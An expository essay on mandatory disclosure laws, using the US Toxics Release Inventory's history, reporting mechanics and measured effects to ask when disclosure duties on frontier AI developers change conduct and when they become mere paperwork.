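# Mandatory disclosure by frontier AI developers, and how disclosure laws turn into paperwork

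## What is a disclosure duty supposed to achieve?

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give stated information to the public or to a government body. It does not limit the activity that the information describes. For example, a law that requires a factory to report its releases of a chemical does not restrict how much it releases. American companies that sell shares to the public have had to publish their accounts since the 1930s. Congress and the states later extended disclosure duties to mortgage lending, packaged food, workplace chemicals and deaths after heart surgery. Right-to-know laws give workers, residents or the public access to information about hazards that others create. The best-known one, passed in 1986, requires US factories to report their toxic releases every year. Since 2025, laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have put disclosure duties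 on the developers of the most advanced AI models.

Some of these duties changed what companies did, but others became formalities. Companies complied with them, and the disclosures either informed nobody or changed nothing. The two are hard to tell apart because a disclosure law, unlike most regulation, does not spell out the conduct its drafters hoped for.

### Permits, standards and liability

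A permit system bars an activity until an authority approves it. A safety standard allows the activity but sets rules for how people must carry it out. In the United States, for example, no accessible part of a product for children aged 12 or under may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest American example, a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general that committed the four biggest cigarette makers to paying an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

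Disclosure leaves more undecided than any of these. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), which compares eighteen disclosure policies, explains the difference by the signals a company receives. A power company that must fit a scrubber to its smokestack knows whether it has complied, but a plant manager who has published how many pounds of pollutants the plant released learns whether that number is acceptable only from the reactions of customers, investors or neighbours. They may not react, and the manager may ignore them if they do.

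Disclosure therefore produces uneven results, and sometimes that is reason enough to choose a different policy. The policy brief *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels showing the lead content and let drivers and filling stations choose. It banned the product instead, because lead can damage children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept leaving some communities more exposed than others.

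### Four kinds of duty

Disclosure duties come in four main kinds, which differ in what the company hands over and who may read it. The first is standardised public figures, which use a fixed unit so that anyone can compare companies. For example, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the US database that grew out of the 1986 law, lists how many pounds of each chemical each factory releases per year. The Environmental Protection Agency, which compiles it, at first saw the requirement as burdensome paperwork, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Toxic Releases to Reduce Pollution*. The second is descriptive public documents, which are mostly prose, such as the frontier AI framework in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The third is confidential reports, which go only to officials. The EU AI Act, for instance, requires developers to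 give authorities information that they need not publish. The fourth is incident notices, which are due when something goes wrong, as when an aircraft operator reports an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board.

The form of a disclosure determines who can react, and to what. Anyone can see whether a figure rose or fell. Prose is harder to compare, but it can explain judgements that no number captures. Confidential reporting keeps information from the public but may encourage candour, which is one reason NASA collects aviation safety reports in confidence on behalf of the aviation regulator. For incident notices, someone has to decide which events count. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list, because overly broad criteria elsewhere have produced so many trivial reports that the important ones were hard to find.

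### From publication to changed conduct

Fung and colleagues describe disclosure as a loop between the organisation that discloses information and the people who use it. The loop starts when a company knows something about a risk that the people exposed to it do not know. Companies usually publish good news voluntarily, so disclosure laws mostly add unfavourable information.

Users then have to factor the new information into decisions they were already making. They will do so only if the information is worth something to them, it reaches them in a form and at a time that suit how they decide, and they understand it. If users act differently as a result, the discloser has to notice, work out why, and find that its own interests are at stake. It may then change its conduct, and its next disclosure starts the cycle again.

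In Los Angeles County, the loop from disclosure to better restaurant hygiene is about as short as it can be. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to post the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, A to C, in the window, where diners see it as they choose where to eat. The owner of a C-graded restaurant can see that customers are staying away and can clean the kitchen. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. This evidence comes from one county, and hygiene is an unusually easy subject for disclosure because public inspectors measure it and a single letter covers most of what a diner wants to know.

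A disclosure law can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. In their example, shoppers read biscuit labels and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels have changed what they buy but have not lowered their risk of heart disease, which the labelling law was meant to do.

The most important users of disclosed information are often organisations. US banks have had to disclose their lending by race and district in some form since 1975. Few mortgage applicants look up these records, but community groups and regulators do, and they have used them to document discrimination. Much of the disclosure duty's force came from a separate law, the Community Reinvestment Act, on lending to poorer neighbourhoods. Banks attended to the data only intermittently, and more closely when they wanted to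 merge, because they then had to satisfy that Act.

A company may also change its behavior before anyone uses what it discloses. Managers who expect bad publicity sometimes reduce a risk before the figures are published, and some learn from reporting. When the law made chief executives sign their companies' toxic release reports, some said they had looked at the total for the first time. So a lack of readers does not prove that a disclosure duty has failed, although it removes the usual reason to expect success.

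Fung and colleagues rated three of the eight American policies they examined most closely as highly effective (company accounts, the Los Angeles grades and mortgage data), three as moderately effective (food labels, toxic releases and workplace chemicals) and two as ineffective (hospital safety data and advance notice of plant closures). The ratings fit their theory well, but they are limited support for it because the same researchers judged both how far each policy had entered people's decisions and how well it had worked. Some of their judgments are also debatable. For example, they class the hospital reporting as ineffective despite listing four studies that found it effective. The loop is more useful as a guide to where a duty can break down than as a proven rule for which duties succeed.

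### Four points of failure

When Fung and colleagues discuss users, they assume that accurate and valuable information is already public. A disclosure duty can fail in two ways before that assumption holds, and it can fail at either of the two steps that follow.

1. The company files nothing, or files late and in part. It may fall outside the law, as fast-food outlets did under the US food-labelling rules, or it may reckon that nobody will check. For years the US Department of Labor reviewed only a small percentage of the financial reports that trade unions owed it, and late and incomplete filings were common.

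2. The filing is uninformative. It may be false or evasive, like the accounts in which the energy trader Enron hid its losses. It may also be accurate and useless to its readers. US employers must provide data sheets on hazardous chemicals at work, and one study found that workers could grasp only about 60 per cent of what the sheets contained.

3. Nobody uses the information. Home buyers could in principle consult the toxic release figures for a neighbourhood, but the figures sit in a technical database that few of them open while looking for a house.

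4. Use has no consequence. Large US employers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closure. The notice is clear, and workers and local officials read it with close attention. By then, though, the company has long since made its decision, and nothing they do is likely to alter it.

The order of the tests matters because each one presupposes those before it. We can now define a "compliance formality" more exactly as a duty that passes the first test but fails at least one of the other three. Such a duty can appear to work from outside, because the filings arrive on time and a regulator who counts them will report full compliance.

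The tests also apply to confidential reports and incident notices, but when only officials may read a filing, they are its users. The third and fourth tests then depend on whether an agency has the staff to study what it receives and the power or the will to act on it.

### Why legislators chose disclosure for frontier AI

Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems that are costly to build and can power many applications. The most capable are frontier models, which the US state laws define as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers know what data went into the training, how the model behaved in tests before its release, which safeguards the company tried and how well they worked. Outsiders cannot easily find this out. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known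 biological threats. The public learned of that test result because the company chose to publish it.

Developers' candour was patchy. In a 2024 index cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 14 major developers scored on average 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about what they did to reduce them. Outside researchers could fill only part of the gap, since many companies' terms of service threatened to ban people who probed the models for safety flaws. Bommasani and colleagues also think that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology that is spreading this fast, so even complete disclosure would leave out risks that nobody has found.

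In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety, and asked three senior scholars for advice on what to do instead. Their report, published in June 2025, endorsed no particular bill. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which legislators would draw on developers' expertise and have them publish what they know about their models' risks, while independent evaluators, protected whistleblowers and incident reports would provide a check on what they publish.

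The case for starting with disclosure rests on what an international report on AI safety calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules written early, on thin evidence, may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for firm evidence may mean acting too late. Disclosure rules let governments act now while they learn more. They are also fairly cheap to comply with, because developers already produce much of the information for internal use. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, follows this pattern. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

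Disclosure by frontier AI developers has a different purpose from restaurant grades, which rely on diners to avoid bad kitchens. Bommasani and colleagues observe that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once the systems are in wide use. In this respect, frontier AI is more like leaded petrol than restaurant hygiene. If uneven protection is unacceptable, disclosure cannot be the whole remedy. Its most important users are then the officials and legislators who must decide whether stricter rules are necessary, and it should be judged by whether it changes their decisions or prompts ones they would not otherwise have made.

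Tobacco, the historical case that Bommasani and colleagues rely on most, both supports and complicates the argument. Cigarette makers publicly stressed doubt even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, and a duty to publish internal findings might have brought the truth out decades earlier. But the companies did have a disclosure duty of a sort. From 1966 each packet had to carry one mild line stating that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Such a weak duty can suit the industry it applies to. The companies had lobbied for that line over anything stronger, and weak federal rules then overrode firmer action by the states.

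*“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age* (Zalnieriute, 2021) argues that technology companies promote transparency because it draws attention to minor procedural matters and away from their substantive obligations. In response to this criticism, Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone does not repair or prevent harm, and they propose two safeguards. First, developers should disclose to the public, so that journalists, researchers and civil society can press for accountability alongside governments. Second, there should be a concrete plan for analysing the disclosures and basing later decisions on them.

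In terms of the four tests, publication increases the number of people who could use the information, and the plan would give their use a consequence. This reply is sound for a well-designed law, but Bommasani and colleagues left the plan for policymakers to write. More than a year later, Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needed a stronger system for evaluating models and sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government.

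## How did the Toxics Release Inventory work?

The Toxics Release Inventory also dealt with a hazard that companies understood better than outsiders did. In the mid-1980s the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the country had no coherent picture of how the main toxic chemicals moved through air, water and land. Regulators were slow to fill this gap, and by 1986 they had finalized testing rules for only 26 of the chemicals already on the market (Graham and Miller, 2001, *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*).

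### Bhopal and the vote in Congress

Demands for chemical information began in the workplace, where campaigners in the 1970s pressed for workers' right to know which substances they were exposed to. The campaign then spread to the neighbourhoods around the plants. Philadelphia's city council took up an early right-to-know ordinance in 1981. One supporter opened the valve on a canister of compressed air while testifying and told the alarmed councillors that they had no need to know what was coming out. The ordinance passed. The journalist Russell (1988) reported in *Your Right To Know What You Breathe And Drink* that some 30 states and many localities had right-to-know laws by 1988.

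The push for a federal law came from two accidents. In December 1984 a cloud of methyl isocyanate, an extremely toxic gas, escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed at least 2,500 people and injured about 200,000, by Russell's figures, and thousands more died later. In August 1985 another Union Carbide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, leaked two pesticide ingredients. *TRI Program Milestones*, published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), records six injured workers and more than a hundred residents sent to hospital. In both accidents the local authorities were unsure what the substance was or how to protect people from it. EPA also counted more than 6,900 toxic releases in the United States over five years, with 135 deaths and nearly 1,500 injuries, according to a law review article on the website MapCruzin.

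The law was about accidents, but an amendment by Representatives Bob Edgar and Gerry Sikorski added everyday pollution. It extended a bill on extremely toxic chemicals to routine emissions with long-term health effects. The House adopted the amendment on 10 December 1985 by 212 votes to 211, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1985 Scorecard Vote* (1985). Edgar argued that people living near these releases deserved to know about them. John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, predicted that the duty would extend even to the neighbourhood hairdresser, as the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported.

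Business groups objected mainly to the paperwork. The Cry Wolf Project's *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act*, a collection of warnings about the law, quotes an official of Reagan's Small Business Administration who called the requirements "regulatory overkill" for more than half a million small firms. A lubricant makers' association expected compliance to take about nine months of one person's work at each plant. According to *Informed Decisions*, an article in the Denver newspaper Westword, the chemical industry and the Reagan administration also lobbied heavily against the law.

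In the Senate, Robert Stafford, Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen negotiated most of the disclosure rules. Two researchers working with INFORM, a New York environmental research group, explained to congressional staff which information was missing. Most environmental groups took little interest, because publishing numbers seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by strict penalties. The sponsors thought reporting would be simple because companies already had the data.

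Manufacturers won several concessions. The law would cover only certain chemicals and industries, so the hairdresser in Dingell's example would not have to report. Plants would report how much of each chemical they released, but not how much they used. Congress created the chemical list by combining two that officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes.

In October 1986 the House passed the final bill containing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act by 386 votes to 27, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House* (1986). The margin is poor evidence of support for disclosure, because the bill mainly renewed the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic dumps, and President Reagan had threatened to veto it over its taxes. He signed it on 17 October.

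### The parts of the Act

The Act begins with emergency planning. *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* (2017), the text in the United States Code, requires each governor to appoint a state commission, which appoints local committees of officials, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and plant owners. Each committee had two years to write a plan for chemical accidents, including evacuation routes. Plants must also notify these bodies immediately when a dangerous chemical escapes.

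The planners work from chemical inventories. A plant sends the local committee, the state commission and the fire department a list of the hazardous chemicals it keeps, and every March it files a form with the amounts. The basic version gives only ranges of amounts for broad categories of hazard. A more detailed version names each chemical and its location on the site, but the Act required plants to supply it only on request. Residents can also request it, in writing and one plant at a time, and the authorities have 45 days to respond.

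Section 313, which created the TRI, covers routine releases, most of them intentional and lawful. The inventories had no national database like the TRI. Susan Hadden, a University of Texas scholar, surveyed people in New Jersey and Massachusetts who had tried to use state right-to-know laws. They talked more about the difficulty of getting the information than about the information itself.

### One filing, step by step

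Suppose a factory with 60 employees makes steel shelving and cleans the parts with dichloromethane, a solvent and suspected carcinogen. It uses 12,000 pounds of the solvent in a year.

The shelving factory's managers first have to check whether they are covered, and they are, because the duty originally applied to manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees. Smaller plants were exempt however much they released. *Emergency Planning and Community Right to Know* (Abell, 1994) lists dry cleaners, public utilities, landfills, incinerators, petrol stations and farms among the major polluters that were also exempt.

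Next they check the reporting threshold, which applies to each listed chemical separately. A plant must report a chemical if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds in a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds. Processing means preparing a chemical for sale, such as by mixing it into a product. The factory's 12,000 pounds of solvent does not end up in the shelves, so the 10,000-pound threshold applies and the factory must file. A paint maker that blended the same amount into its paint would not have to. Congress phased in the higher threshold, which was 75,000 pounds for the first reports and 50,000 for the second.

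Both thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, not how much escapes. A plant can therefore have to report a chemical even if almost none of it escapes, while a smaller user that lets 9,000 pounds evaporate does not.

The factory then completes a Form R, the long version of the report, for each chemical above the threshold. Some plants may now use a shorter Form A. Under section 313, Form R has to provide for:

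- the plant's name, location and main business;
- whether it manufactures, processes or otherwise uses the chemical, and for what general purpose;
- the largest amount on site at any time in the year, as a range;
- the treatment or disposal method for each stream of waste, with an estimate of how well the treatment works;
- the quantity that entered each part of the environment, such as air or water, during the year;
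- a senior official's signature certifying that the report is accurate and complete.

The factory does not have to measure anything new. It may use monitoring data it already collects under other laws or, where it has none, a reasonable estimate. For example, it might take the 12,000 pounds it used, subtract the 3,000 pounds it shipped away as waste, and report the other 9,000 as a release to the air. This kept compliance cheap, but it also meant that a reported figure could change when the pollution had not. After the pulp and paper industry's trade association adopted new estimating methods for 1994, reported methanol emissions rose sharply, at some mills tenfold.

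To protect a trade secret, a company may withhold only the specific identity of the chemical. It must still report the quantities and give a generic class in place of the name. It must also give EPA the real name and its reasons for withholding it. The company must show that it has kept the name confidential, that no other law makes it public, that disclosure would probably do it substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not readily discover the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone may petition EPA to reject the claim, and a company that makes a frivolous claim faces a $25,000 penalty. Abell considers the burden of proof hard to meet.

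Plants send the form to EPA and the state by 1 July, covering the previous calendar year. They now file online, and according to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*, the agency publishes preliminary figures for each plant in mid-July, the complete data in October and a national analysis in January. The first round took longer, with plants reporting their 1987 releases in July 1988 and EPA publishing its first national report in June 1989.

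Under the original Act, a plant that failed to file faced a penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counted as a separate violation. *Who Must Submit TRI Reports Due July 1*, a guide from the training firm Lion, lists the current daily maximum as $71,545. Any person may also sue a plant that has not filed, after giving 60 days' notice, unless EPA is already pursuing the case. The court may award the winning side its legal costs. Citizens can also sue EPA if it does not set up the database. The Act sets no limit on releases, so citizens cannot use it to sue a plant for releasing too much.

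Even with these penalties, many companies missed the first deadline. EPA had expected about 30,000 plants to send in 300,000 forms, but according to its *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*, just over 19,000 plants sent in 74,000 forms. Plants had fewer chemicals to report than EPA had assumed, and many companies did not realise that the law affected them. An early analysis also found a high rate of errors in the forms.

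### Who used the figures

Companies were among the first to use their own figures. Some executives learned their company's total releases for the first time, and plant managers got a fuller view of their own sites because the reports listed each factory's releases to air, water and land together.

Monsanto, a chemical company based in St Louis, prepared for more than a year, making slide shows and videotapes and testing its message on focus groups. It estimated that its US plants had released about 20 million pounds of chemicals into the air in 1987. In late June 1988, just before the deadline, it told employees, neighbours and reporters that its emissions posed no health risk and promised to cut air emissions by 90 per cent by the end of 1991. Newspapers in St Louis and Chicago put the promise in their headlines. Monsanto's community relations manager called the Act "the best law that ever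 happened to the chemical industry".

Monsanto made its pledge partly because it feared regulation. In a later document, the company explained that voluntary cuts had let it reduce waste in ways that suited its businesses, rather than having to follow prescriptive rules. Its US air emissions had fallen by less than 90 per cent, which it explained by saying that the goal had been worldwide. The pledge is good evidence that publication can prompt a company to act, but Congress was debating stricter limits on toxic air pollution at the time.

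The press was slow to show interest. In June 1988, chemical companies in Port Arthur, Texas, invited reporters to lunch to hear about their emissions, but hardly any came. The others were covering a court dispute over a hippie gathering in the east Texas woods. Russell found little public reaction in the first months, partly because the government had not yet made the figures easy to obtain.

Local groups did more with the reports. In August 1988 the Silicon Valley Toxics Coalition, in San Jose, California, calculated that 25 local companies were discharging 12 million pounds of 34 chemicals. It published a "dirty dozen" that included IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and called for reduction targets like Monsanto's. The companies complained that the group had lumped air releases with waste sent off site. They could argue over the figures because both sides had access to the same reports. Elsewhere,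 according to a summary on MapCruzin, citizen groups used the data to sue polluters and negotiate "good neighbour" agreements with plants.

People in Rochester, New York, were already worried about pollution under Eastman Kodak's film factory when the figures came out. Kodak reported 26 million pounds of releases in the area, including 9 million pounds of the solvent that had been found underground. One member of a neighbourhood group told Russell that he was now more concerned about the air and was moving to a suburb. Few of his neighbours could do the same. Kodak set up financial incentives to stabilise the local housing market.

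State officials often had the reports but not the staff to read them. "We have file cabinets filling up. We have no idea what it means," Missouri's environmental emergency coordinator told Russell. He had temporary clerical help and thought he needed 15 to 20 people. The new duty was failing the third test at his office, because nobody there could use the information. Government use improved over time. Grayson (1992), in *The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990*, credits TRI data with helping to direct national, state and local work on industrial pollution.

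EPA soon used the results to set up the 33/50 programme, which aimed to cut releases and transfers of 17 high-priority chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. It asked the 600 companies that reported the largest volumes to take part voluntarily. According to an early progress report, 236 of them had made clear commitments.

Congress used the totals in its debate on air pollution. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that US industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as "environmental paranoia". The total in the first TRI reports was 2.7 billion pounds, more than thirty times as much. Graham and Miller consider the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required new controls on toxic air emissions, a political decision that gained support from these numbers. In this case disclosure helped lead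 to regulation, and the main hope for disclosure by AI developers is that it will do the same.

Investors probably mattered too. *Environmental Information Disclosure* (Beierle 2003) describes them as one of many sources of pressure, along with environmental groups, the press, local communities and rival companies.

### More data, more industries and other countries

The first reports contained a lot about releases but little about how plants could avoid producing waste. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 added yearly data on how much waste plants recycled, treated or burned for energy. It also required plants to describe how they had reduced waste at source, for example by redesigning a process or replacing an ingredient. Most of the reported waste fell into the new categories. In 1999 manufacturers released only about 10 per cent of their reported toxic waste into the environment, while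 they recycled about 43 per cent and treated about 32 per cent. Industry groups repeatedly blocked a further requirement that plants report how much of each chemical they used.

EPA widened the TRI in other ways during the 1990s. In 1994 it nearly doubled the list of chemicals, to more than 600. The list now covers more than 800 chemicals and categories, according to EPA's *Toxics Release Inventory Reporting Requirements*. In 1997 EPA added seven industries, including mining and electricity generation. Metal mining, which the TRI had left out for its first decade, had the largest releases by weight of any industry. In 1999, 108 metal mines reported 4 billion pounds of releases, while the roughly 20,700 plants in the original industries reported 2.3 billion combined.

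Other countries set up similar databases, usually called pollutant release and transfer registers. Canada's was similar enough in design that a North American environmental commission published yearly comparisons with the US figures. A United Nations protocol adopted in Kyiv in 2003 requires the countries that join it to keep public registers of this kind.

### What made the figures usable

The same Act required both the chemical inventories and the TRI, and often the same plants supplied both, but the TRI figures were much easier to compare. One reason was that Congress required all plants to report in the same unit, even though it let them estimate the amounts. Anyone could therefore add up the pounds released by a factory, a company or the whole country.

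The inventory's totals showed the scale of industrial releases but little about their danger, because a pound of a mild irritant counted as much as a pound of a potent carcinogen. Several chemical companies pointed out that sodium sulfate, a salt they considered low-risk, made up more than 90 per cent of their discharges to water. An EPA official likewise warned that releasing 100 tons did not make a plant twice as great a problem as one releasing 50. When EPA announced its first national total, 22.5 billion pounds, in April 1989, officials called it "startling", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

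Each report also covered a single chemical at a single named plant. A national total could help Waxman in Congress, but residents of San Jose or Rochester needed to know what the factory nearby released. Because the report named the plant, they also knew whom to approach. Company-wide totals would have been far less useful to local groups.

Yearly reporting put pressure on companies even when nobody could say what level of emissions was acceptable. Reporters and campaigners could compare each year's figures with the last and check promises such as Monsanto's. According to Graham and Miller, executives whose companies appeared on lists of top polluters wanted above all to be off the list the next time it came out. This favoured quick fixes, such as changing cleaning procedures or making simple chemical substitutions, over slower changes to products and processes. Yearly totals also did not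 show when releases happened. Environmental groups had asked EPA to collect data on short peaks, which can affect health differently from steady releases, but EPA chose the simpler form.

Finally, the data were open, so people outside government could improve on the way EPA presented them. The Act required a database that anyone could reach by computer, though few households could at the time. EPA first distributed the data on tapes and disks, then on CD-ROM and, from the mid-1990s, over the internet. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website that cost about $450,000 to build and combined the TRI with other public databases. Visitors could type in a postcode, see the polluters in their county, rank them in various ways and send a prewritten fax to a company's president. Almost immediately, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers' Association warned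 member companies that they would have to start cutting their releases further.

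## Did publishing the figures reduce pollution?

The evidence that pollution fell is much stronger than the evidence that publishing the figures caused the fall. According to Beierle, EPA once called the TRI one of the most effective environmental programmes Congress had ever passed. In a tribute on EPA's *The TRI 35th Anniversary*, the former senator Tom Udall credits the TRI and its foreign imitators with dramatic reductions achieved "simply by shining a spotlight" on releases. Udall is right only if the fall in reported releases was real and publication caused it.

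### The fall in reported releases

The totals are misleading because EPA kept changing what facilities had to report. In 1988, more than 22,000 facilities reported nearly 5 billion pounds of releases, according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*. In 2023, by EPA's count, 21,669 facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds. But the 2023 total includes chemicals and industries that EPA has added since 1988, such as metal mining, which now accounts for most of the waste that facilities put on or under the land.

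To avoid this problem, EPA also calculates the trend for a constant list of chemicals and industries whose reporting rules have not changed since 1988. EPA's *2008 Key Findings* reports that the total for this list fell by 65 per cent, or 1.94 billion pounds, between 1988 and 2008. That implies a drop from about 3 billion pounds to about 1 billion. The number of facilities reporting fell by 22 per cent over the same period.

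For more recent years, EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that chemical releases fell by 54 per cent between 1998 and 2023, while the US economy grew by 74 per cent. This figure can't be added to the 65 per cent, because the periods overlap and the lists differ. Most of the improvement also happened fairly long ago. Releases fell by 21 per cent between 2014 and 2023, but changed little in the last few of those years.

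The size of the reported decline depends on the list used, even over short periods. For 1988 to 1999, Beierle gives a fall of 46 per cent, while Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, give about 40 per cent. The reported decline is still large on any of these lists.

### Falls that happen only on paper

Plants may estimate their figures, so they can report lower releases without releasing less. The National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group, made this complaint early on, in *Phantom Reductions* (1990). It examined some of the largest falls that plants had reported and attributed most of them to changes in reporting rules, estimating methods and production.

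The reporting threshold can also make a small reduction in emissions look like a complete one. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent to clean metal parts in one year, and 9,000 pounds of it evaporate. The plant must file a report because it used more than 10,000 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and emits 8,600, but files nothing because it is below the threshold.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
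|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent used (pounds) | 10,400 | 9,900 | −4.8% |
| Solvent emitted (pounds) | 9,000 | 8,600 | −4.4% |
| Emissions in the public record (pounds) | 9,000 | none | −100% |

A hundred plants like this one would take 900,000 pounds off the reported national total while emitting only 40,000 pounds less. Nobody could work out the true figure from the database, because the missing report shows only that the plant used no more than 10,000 pounds, so it could have emitted anything between zero and 10,000. The plant may have closed, stopped its emissions, or increased them by as much as 11 per cent.

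Plants can also rise above the threshold, and then the record exaggerates the increase. The errors would roughly cancel if equal numbers crossed each way, but when industry is using less of a chemical, more plants drop below the threshold than rise above it. A manager who wants the plant out of the database also has a reason to get down to 9,900 pounds and little reason to go further.

The economist Lori Bennear calculated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that plants dropping below the threshold could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. EPA's constant list does not correct for this, because it holds the chemicals and industries fixed but not the plants. The 22 per cent of facilities that disappeared from it by 2008 probably include some that closed and others that only fell below the threshold.

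Plants can also improve their figures by reclassifying waste. In *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), Natan and Miller traced part of the reported reductions at large plants to changes in accounting. Some plants, for example, had begun to treat their recycling as a step in production, so they no longer had to report the material as waste. This affected the totals for all waste more than those for releases, since recycled material was never counted as a release.

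No one checked the forms very closely, either. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui 2005) describes the data as full of errors, such as wrong postcodes and plants whose reported total releases were smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants at a time. Researchers widely regard the 1987 reports as unreliable, which is a good reason to measure the trend from 1988.

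Companies do not control what air monitors record, so the monitors provide an independent check on reported emissions. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared plants' reported emissions with the concentrations measured by nearby EPA monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported.

De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the monitor readings and the plants' reports against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural sets of figures in which about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. The monitor readings followed the pattern, but the plants' reports for two heavily regulated chemicals, lead and nitric acid, did not. Some plants may have misreported on purpose, or many may have rounded their estimates or used the same rough formula, which would also disturb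 the pattern. The monitors are an imperfect check because there are few of them and they also pick up pollution from traffic and small businesses that the TRI does not cover.

Together, these criticisms make the size of the fall uncertain, but they do not explain all of it. Even Bennear's highest estimate accounts for less than half of the Massachusetts decline.

### Pounds and danger

Even an accurate total in pounds would be a poor guide to harm. In *It Is Time to Reevaluate the Toxic Release Inventory*, Dudley imagines neighbours learning that a plant emits six toxic and potentially carcinogenic chemicals, including acetaldehyde, caffeic acid and estragole. All six, she notes, are likely to be in a platter of fresh fruit. Dudley directed regulatory studies at the Mercatus Center, a research institute generally sceptical of regulation, but EPA accepted her basic point. It admitted, when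 it set new rules for reporting dioxins, a group of highly toxic by-products, that reporting them by weight would not let communities evaluate the risk.

EPA has tried to correct for this by multiplying the pounds of each chemical by a toxicity weight. It uses an inhalation weight for releases to air, an ingestion weight for releases to water, and the higher of the two for all other releases. On the cancer scale, asbestos has a weight of 1,000,000 and inhaled arsenic has a weight of 31,000.

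Weighting can reverse a trend. Between 2007 and 2008, releases of the chemicals on the cancer scale fell by 6 per cent in pounds but rose by 10 per cent in weighted pounds, largely because waste companies disposed of more asbestos. From 2001 to 2008, the weighted total fell by 53 per cent and the pounds by only 33 per cent, but EPA warned that a change in how mines reported could explain much of the fall over those seven years.

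Weighted pounds do not measure risk either. Asbestos made up 78 per cent of the cancer-weighted total in 2008, yet 71 per cent of it went into on-site landfills for hazardous waste, where people are unlikely to breathe it. EPA's method does not account for where a chemical goes after its release or how many people live nearby. It also leaves out 23 per cent of the reported chemicals, including dioxins, because EPA has no weights for them.

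A few plants can dominate the national figures for a very toxic chemical. Reported dioxin releases fell by 77 per cent between 2007 and 2008, entirely because three chemical manufacturers reported sending much less to ordinary landfills.

### Did investors punish polluters?

The effect of publication is hard to show because nobody kept national records of toxic releases before 1987. Bui points out that this rules out any direct test of how plants responded when the TRI began. Researchers instead looked for signs that someone had used the figures to pressure companies, and many started with the stock market.

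Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the day in June 1989 when EPA first released the data. The more pollution a company had reported, the more likely newspapers and magazines were to write about its releases. Hamilton also calculated each company's abnormal return, the difference between how its shares moved that day and how they would normally have moved given the rest of the market. By this measure, companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value.

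Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell furthest on the day the figures were published later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry. We would expect this if managers respond to their shareholders. But investors may also have sold shares in the companies that faced the highest clean-up costs or the strictest new regulation, and those companies would have had reasons to cut emissions anyway.

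Bui found a flaw in the share-price studies. Their method treats each company's abnormal return as separate evidence, which is reasonable if the events happen on different days, but EPA released every company's figures at once. If the oil price fell that morning, all oil companies' shares would fall together, and a hundred companies would provide little more evidence than one. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant abnormal returns for petroleum companies, and the returns of those that reported to the TRI were much like the returns of those that did not.

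Bui's correction weakens Hamilton's result but doesn't overturn it, because it covers only one industry. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) reports that the reaction of share prices varies by industry and that there was none in pulp and paper. Bui also describes a 1998 study of chemical companies by Khanna and others, who concluded that publishing the data once may not affect investors but publishing it repeatedly does, because investors can then compare one year with another. Companies whose share prices fell then reduced their releases on site but sent more waste elsewhere. Companies whose share prices had risen also sent more waste elsewhere.

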